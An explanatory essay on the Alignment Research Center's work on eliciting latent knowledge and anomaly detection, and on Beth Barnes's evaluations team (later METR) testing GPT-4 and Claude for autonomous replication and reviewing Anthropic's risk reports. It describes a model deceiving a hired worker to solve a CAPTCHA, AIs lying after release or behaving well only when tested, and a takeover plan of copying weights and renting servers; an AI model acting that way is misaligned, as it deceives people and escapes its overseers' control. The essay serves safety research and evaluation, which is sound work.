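A visitor to ARC raised a more practical objection in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025). They thought ELK made sense as philosophy but had trouble translating it into experiments on current models. ARC had already reached a similar conclusion in late 2022. Its *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* argues that existing models pose hard problems in detecting unusual behaviour but no hard cases of ELK, and recommends that experimenters work on the detection problems instead.

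### Mechanistic anomaly detection

By then ARC was working almost entirely on the approach that *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* had singled out as most exciting, examining the reasons for consistency. Developers would look for the reason the predictor forecasts that the camera will show a diamond, and check whether it is the normal reason, instead of designing another loss to favour the translator. ARC called this mechanistic anomaly detection.

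Developers start with situations in which the diamond looks safe and is safe, and find an explanation of how the predictor's calculations produce the images. For example, the diamond may look the same in every frame because the cameras detect light from a stable arrangement of atoms. When the predictor forecasts a safe-looking diamond in a new situation, the developers test whether the same explanation applies. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the image stays the same only because the thief designed the fake to match. The original explanation fails even if the fake is a perfect copy, because the diamond's atoms did not stay in place.

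More generally, let *f*(*x*) measure some behaviour of the model in situation *x*, such as whether it predicts a safe-looking diamond. Let E[*f*] be the average of *f* in training. For a new situation *x*\*, the developers want to know how much of the difference *f*(*x*\*) − E[*f*] comes from the causes that make *f* vary in training.

A behaviour can have many causes, and the training data might include a little tampering. ARC therefore sets a limit, ε, that is larger than the share of cases due to bad causes. It treats any set of causes that accounts for at least 1 − ε of the behaviour as plausibly good. Suppose the diamond looks safe in 90 per cent of cases because nobody entered, in 9.5 per cent because guards stopped a thief, and in 0.5 per cent because of tampering. If ε is 1 per cent, every plausibly good set must include the first two causes but can leave out tampering. When a new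 prediction depends on tampering, at least one plausibly good set fails to explain it, so the developers reject the plan. They would also reject a plan that relied on a harmless cause as rare as tampering.

The method may also treat a good new idea as an anomaly, such as a clever defence against thieves when nobody tried to steal the diamond in training. ARC suggested using two sensors, a camera and a pressure plate under the diamond, to tell such a defence from tampering. If a defence succeeds, both readings are normal because the diamond is safe. A thief who fakes the readings has to interfere with both sensors, and the diamond's safety is no longer the common cause of the readings. ARC left this idea mostly undeveloped until it had a better account of explanations.

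The method might also expose an AI that gives honest answers during training in order to survive, then lies after release. Both kinds of answer may come from the same parts of the network, but for different reasons. To make progress measurable, ARC suggested experiments with backdoors. Researchers train a model to behave differently when an input contains a hidden trigger, then test whether a method can recognise those inputs. They know the right answer in every case, so they can score the method even on very small models.

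### The presumption of independence

All this depends on a definition of "explanation", which ARC did not have. It did not expect anyone to prove that a complicated predictor will keep representing the diamond as a stable object. In November 2022 it published *Formalizing the presumption of independence*, about arguments that are weaker than proofs but can be useful without being certain. ARC called the problem of formalizing such arguments central to its approach to ELK.

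Presuming independence means treating two things as unrelated until there is a reason to think otherwise. Twin primes, pairs such as 11 and 13, are a simple example. Near one million, about 1 number in 13.8 is prime. If *n* and *n* + 2 were independent, both would be prime about 1 time in 190. But a prime of this size is odd, so *n* + 2 is odd too, which doubles its chance of being prime and raises the estimate to about 1 in 95. If *n* is prime, *n* + 2 also has a 1 in 2 chance of being divisible by 3, compared with 1 in 3 for an ordinary number, which lowers the estimate to about 1 in 127. Each new argument improves the estimate, although none proves it correct.

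ARC wanted a general method for making and revising such estimates about neural networks. It spent about a third of its research time on this and another third on using the resulting explanations to detect anomalies. It also needed a way to find the explanations automatically, and thought there was a good chance that none existed. Christiano remained optimistic, partly because the hardest examples seemed to be ones where training could not find the direct translator even with correct labels. In those cases other approaches to ELK would probably fail too.

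### The forecast for 2022

The ELK report had forecast significant progress by the end of 2022, towards either a solution or a clear sense of why the problem is hard. ARC did not find a solution, but it replaced a long list of possible penalties with a three-part plan and could say which part looked hardest. However, the whole plan relied on explanations that ARC could not yet define, and ARC had not shown why ELK itself was hard. The forecast was right only if a better statement of the problem counts as significant progress.

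### ARC's research in 2026

ARC still describes its work as an approach to the agenda in the ELK report, but it no longer focuses on anomaly detection. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, from June 2026, an ARC researcher describes anomaly detection as "mostly on the back burner". The researcher could not explain how it would work, and nobody had managed to state it as a precise mathematical conjecture.

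Much of the current research concerns the matching sampling principle. This conjecture holds that, for any type of network, some method of estimating a network's behaviour from its internal workings does at least as well as running it on sample inputs, when averaged over random networks of that type. Sampling is a poor way to find rare disasters because a developer could test a model a million times and never see a failure that occurs once in a billion uses. ARC hopes to estimate how often such failures would occur by analysing what the model has learned, and then train the model to make them less likely.

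The researcher illustrates the difference with the problem of estimating an average score for the whole numbers up to 2³⁰, roughly a billion. Each number scores +1 if it has an even number of prime factors and −1 if it has an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 numbers and their scores add up to 40. Sampling means assuming that the rest are similar, which gives an estimated average of 40/1,000, or 0.04. ARC's approach is to presume that the unchecked scores are unrelated to these and average zero, which gives 40/2³⁰, or about 0.00000004. ARC wants to avoid assuming that unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour because a deceptive model might behave well only when people are testing it.

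According to AIcrowd, which runs machine learning competitions, ARC has methods that beat sampling on wide networks with random weights but break down as the networks get deeper. The two organisations set up a contest in 2026 to improve these methods. Entrants receive a network's weights and try to predict each neuron's average activity more accurately than they could by sampling, which means running the network on a comparable number of inputs. The prizes total at least $100,000, according to ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge*. The random networks have not learned anything, so they have no latent knowledge to elicit. The eventual goal is to make the methods work on trained networks, which is much harder. In January 2026, Hilton wrote about models with fewer than 1,500 parameters that still lacked an interpretation, in a post listed in LessWrong's index *Alignment Research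 Center (ARC)*.

David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, doubts that a search for explanations would find the ones that matter for safety. The concern raised in the discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda* (Matolcsi, 2025) is that a model's hidden plans may not affect its performance in training. The search would have to explain those plans without wasting effort on countless other details that also have no effect. Someone who had returned to ARC replied in 2026 that ARC now had much clearer and bolder answers to most such questions, though Matolcsi might not find them more comforting.

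Christiano came back to ARC as executive director in August 2026, after working at the US government's AI Safety Institute. He thinks ARC's plan depends on two assumptions. The first is that every behaviour of a neural network has a good explanation, which he considers very likely. The second is that finding the explanation is not much harder than training the network to produce the behaviour, and he gives this less than even odds. He puts ARC's chance of achieving its most ambitious goals at about 10 per cent before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. He told Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, that no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. If ARC's approach is going to fail, he thinks there is a significant chance that the researchers will find out within 6 to 12 months of his return.

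## Beth Barnes's evaluations team and what it tested

ARC's theorists worried about AI systems far more capable than any that existed. But in 2022 Beth Barnes, who had moved to ARC from OpenAI, began testing the language models then available. Her team wanted to know how close these models were to being able to gain power. Barnes hoped AI companies would eventually use such tests to decide whether to train larger models.

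### The first recruits

In November 2021 Barnes published a proposal for measuring the alignment of current models. In July 2022, when she already had three or four contractors and interns, she advertised for three to ten contractors in *Help ARC evaluate capabilities of current language models (still need people)* (2022). The work paid $50 an hour for at least 20 hours a week. It resembled a text-based game in which a model tries to earn money and make copies of itself, while a person describes what happens after each move. Knowledge of hacking or social engineering (tricking people into giving away information or access) was useful but not essential.

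In September Barnes also advertised for a researcher and a software engineer. By then two contractors were working full time, and three research fellows and an intern had spent the summer on the project. Barnes told applicants that she had only a few months' experience as a manager and that the team expected to change direction often.

She reported to Christiano. Holden Karnofsky, who sat on ARC's board and was co-chief executive of Open Philanthropy, also advised her. Otherwise the project had little to do with the rest of ARC.

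### From a takeover story to a list of tasks

The team began by asking what a model would have to do to gain power, given how carefully people guarded and monitored AI systems at the time. In one possible plan, the model copies its weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, off the developer's computers by hacking them or deceiving an employee. It then earns money through crime or ordinary work and rents servers to run more copies of itself.

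Each stage depends on smaller abilities, such as writing a convincing email or installing software on a remote machine. The team measured these with capability evaluations, which test what a model can do. If a model could do enough of the tasks to carry out a whole plan, its developer would have a warning. If not, the team would report which abilities the model lacked and how close it was to having them.

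The missing abilities matter most, as a hypothetical plan with four necessary steps shows. Suppose the steps are independent, and a model succeeds at three of them 90 per cent of the time and at the fourth 2 per cent of the time. The plan then works about 1.5 per cent of the time. If a better prompt raises success at the fourth step to 60 per cent, the plan works about 44 per cent of the time, although the model has not changed. The model might also find another plan that avoids the fourth step.

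Barnes therefore asked contractors to challenge their own reassuring conclusions. They looked for steps that seemed essential to gaining power and very hard for current models, then tried to argue that a model could avoid the step or manage it with the right prompt, extra training or an automated helper. ARC's theoretical work used a similar contest between a builder and a breaker, but the contractors could test their ideas on a real model.

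The team also wanted to predict what the next generation of models could do, since a company needs a warning before it trains a dangerous model. It planned to check its predictions on older models, using one generation to forecast the abilities of the next. It also hoped the tests would improve forecasts of when AI would become dangerous and show people who underestimated current models what those models could already do.

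### How the 2022 tests worked

Barnes's team wrote software that let a language model work through a long task one step at a time. At each step the model proposed several actions, and either the model or a person chose one. The software could run the chosen action as a command on a computer or pass part of the task to another copy of the model, as in amplification. Contractors added their own actions, rated the model's suggestions and labelled the abilities each step required.

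For example, a model that needs a server might propose searching for a cheap provider, asking a stranger for a password, or writing its own web browser. A contractor might rate the first action highest and describe a sign-up page that asks for a phone number. If the model then repeated the same search several times, the researchers could see in the record where it got stuck. They could also follow the whole tree of tasks and subtasks to see which kinds of steps caused trouble.

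By September 2022 the team had tried this on models such as OpenAI's text-davinci-002. It reported some surprising abilities that would help a model seek power, and weaknesses that kept the models from succeeding. It gave no scores and did not list the abilities, so outsiders could not judge how close the models had come to succeeding.

When a model got stuck, a contractor normally wrote its next action. The team had also found that a short prompt such as "Am I confused?" was often enough to get the model moving again, and thought that software could probably add such prompts automatically. A tester who had not tried such prompts might have recorded the model as unable to do the task.

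This problem affects every negative result, because a failure may come from the test setup. It also matters after testing, since the developer may keep improving the model and a thief may try harder than the testers did to draw out its abilities. Barnes's team, by then called METR, was still studying the problem two years later, with agents built on GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. METR (2024) recommended that developers allow a safety margin for such improvements when they interpret test results.

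### The tests of GPT-4 and Claude

OpenAI and Anthropic gave the team access to GPT-4 and Claude before releasing them. The team tested the models for what it called autonomous replication, the ability of an AI to survive on a cloud server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. The team published its account of the tests on 19 March 2023, in Barnes's *More information about the dangerous capability evaluations we did with GPT-4 and Claude*.

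The team, by then called ARC Evals, described a typical test on its website. The researchers gave the model a task, such as installing an open-source language model on a server, and explained how to run code and control a browser. The model reasoned in writing and proposed an action. If the action was safe and legal, the researchers carried it out and returned the result. Otherwise they simulated the result. For example, if the model proposed emailing a stranger, a researcher received the email instead and wrote the reply. When the model got stuck, the team made simple changes to the prompt and tried again.

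Neither model could replicate autonomously in these tests, and ARC Evals wrote that even the best public models seemed unable to do fairly basic parts of this task. In one widely reported test, GPT-4 got a hired online worker to solve a CAPTCHA, a puzzle meant to keep out bots, by claiming to have poor eyesight. But a researcher had suggested the hiring site and operated the browser for GPT-4.

In August 2023 the team published a more systematic study of four agents it had built from GPT-4 and Claude. The team gave the agents twelve tasks, ranging from finding information in a computer's files to carrying out a phishing attack, which included researching the target and building a fake website. The agents completed only the easiest tasks, though they made some progress on harder ones.

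These results are better evidence of what the team's agents could do than of the limits of GPT-4 and Claude. The team had not fine-tuned the models (trained them further) to correct particular weaknesses, and OpenAI acknowledged that the team had not tested the final version of GPT-4. ARC Evals said its tests were not yet robust and that it had not completed what it would consider an authoritative evaluation of any model.

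A model might also do serious damage without replicating autonomously, and might not be inclined to replicate even if it could. ARC Evals regarded inability to replicate as one possible part of a safety argument, meaning a simple, testable case that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe. Once a model could replicate, its developer would need another argument, such as that strong security confines it or that it is demonstrably aligned.

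### Whether the tests were themselves dangerous

Some readers objected that the team was teaching models to do the things it feared. If GPT-4 had been able to escape, connecting it to the internet and asking it to try would have been reckless. Barnes had addressed this in her September 2022 advertisement, arguing that it was better to see AI systems attempt a takeover while they could not yet succeed. She added that the team would sometimes decide not to pursue or publish a line of work.

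After the GPT-4 tests, a member of ARC replied to critics that the evaluation was much less likely to lead to a takeover than OpenAI's planned release of the same model, and that the greater danger was that people would underestimate what models could do. The comparison is persuasive for GPT-4, which OpenAI soon made available to millions of people, but it would be weaker for a model that its developer kept private. The ARC member also conceded that caution would matter more with smarter models and with fine-tuning.

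*Managing risks of our own work* (2023) reports that experimenters sometimes let an agent take several routine steps without approving each one. Based on its own results, the team thought the agents could not have hidden what they were doing or found and used serious security flaws. So the safety of the procedure depended partly on the conclusion it was meant to test. Starting with low-risk tests can make this reasoning less circular, but the argument gets weaker as models improve.

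Publication carried a separate risk, because good software for testing agents is also useful for building them. The team pointed out that others had independently developed LangChain, a popular toolkit for such agents, before ARC Evals published its work. The team also appointed an outside committee to advise on its riskiest decisions. The members had no legal power over the team but could criticise it in public, according to ARC Evals' document *Catastrophic Risk Oversight Committee*.

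### From a threshold to company policies

Barnes's 2022 advertisement proposed a commitment that AI companies might eventually make. A company whose model reached capability threshold X would not train a larger one until it had met alignment threshold Y. In the meantime, companies could let the team test models before release, as practice for stronger commitments.

The team started with capabilities, which it had begun to measure at least roughly, and planned to work on tests of alignment later. Nobody had a reliable method for measuring alignment, because a deceptive model could behave well whenever it recognised a test. A solution to ELK might have provided such a method.

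The ARC Evals website soon described broader conditions that a model able to replicate might need to meet: strong protection against theft, monitoring that would quickly detect unintended actions, and evidence that it consistently did what its users and developers intended. The team had not decided whether to establish such standards, but considered certifying companies that met them.

In September 2023, ARC Evals set out the idea of a responsible scaling policy, in which a company states how capable a model it can handle safely with its current protective measures. The policy also states when the company would stop training or releasing more capable models until those measures improved. Anthropic published the first such policy that month and thanked ARC Evals for its help, particularly on tests of autonomy. OpenAI adopted a similar framework in December. These policies kept the conditional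 form of Barnes's proposal, but their most specific requirements concerned security and misuse, which companies knew how to check better than they did alignment.

The promise to stop has since weakened. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports the AI policy advocate Nathan Calvin's complaint that version 3 of Anthropic's policy abandons the company's unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot show that the risk is acceptable. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

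Anthropic still uses capability thresholds. One concerns AI that speeds up AI research, as Cotra (2026) explains in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Anthropic will consider it met when overall progress is, or is about to be, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. The speedup must also plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs. Anthropic told prospective investors in late 2026 that it might "imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra, the second author of the ELK report, now works with Barnes at METR. She thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold, though she had not seen the confidential evidence.

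### Separation from ARC

ARC announced in September 2023 that the evaluations team would become an independent nonprofit. By December the team was using the name METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research. The two groups had always worked separately, so the split changed little about either group's research.

METR was still not independent of the companies whose models it tests after it left ARC. In May 2024 Barnes published a clarification that METR had not meant to claim to have audited any company. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR has too few staff to oversee Anthropic and has close social ties to it, and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. METR itself discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It works in Constellation, a shared research centre that also hosts some of those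 employees. Barnes's team already had its offices there in 2022.

METR now gets much more access than it had to GPT-4. In early 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot study of the risks from AI agents they used internally, which METR published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). But companies still control what METR can publish. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that Anthropic had removed evidence, but outsiders cannot check the reasoning from that evidence to the conclusions.

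METR does criticise Anthropic in public, which answers the suspicion that it approves whatever it reads. In May 2026, it reviewed Anthropic's argument that its model Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research (METR, 2026). METR found that the argument relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". It agreed with the conclusion only because of other evidence, including its own tests. But METR can't make a company act on its criticism, so the review doesn't answer Gyges's point about authority.

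### What METR measures now

METR's best-known measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length here means how long the task takes a skilled person. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, researchers estimate this time for each task and fit a curve to the model's successes and failures. The curve can be written as

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^β),

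where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half. With a horizon of four hours and a β of 1, for example, a model would complete 80 per cent of one-hour tasks and 20 per cent of sixteen-hour tasks. The horizon does not measure how long the model itself works, and it doesn't mean that people can rely on the model for tasks of that length.

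METR's original chart showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every four months, which would be an eightfold increase in a year. In November 2026 Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. They found that some abilities were still improving exponentially, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), but that progress was getting harder to measure. Barnes and Brian Goodrich, one of her two full-time contractors in 2022, are among its co-authors.

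The models did worse on tasks that require judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful, Newsroom America reports. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Such tasks matter for automating research, which involves choosing what to work on. Developers have improved models at coding and mathematics by rewarding them for answers that a computer can check, but this is harder when success is ill-defined or slow to confirm. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, welcomed METR's more creative tests but said that a fuller understanding would take much more work.

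In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models of July 2026 posed a low risk of catastrophe from misalignment. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and called their review relatively lightweight (*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026). Anthropic had the right to veto the review or cut parts of it, but removed nothing. METR made minor changes after comments from Anthropic and kept all its conclusions.

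Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and judged its report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. They were also not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

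ARC Evals said in 2023 that a model's inability to do harm could support a safety argument only until models became capable enough. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) suggests that this point may be close for at least one kind of risk. METR agreed that the July models posed a low risk of catastrophe through automated research, but thought they had plausibly crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.
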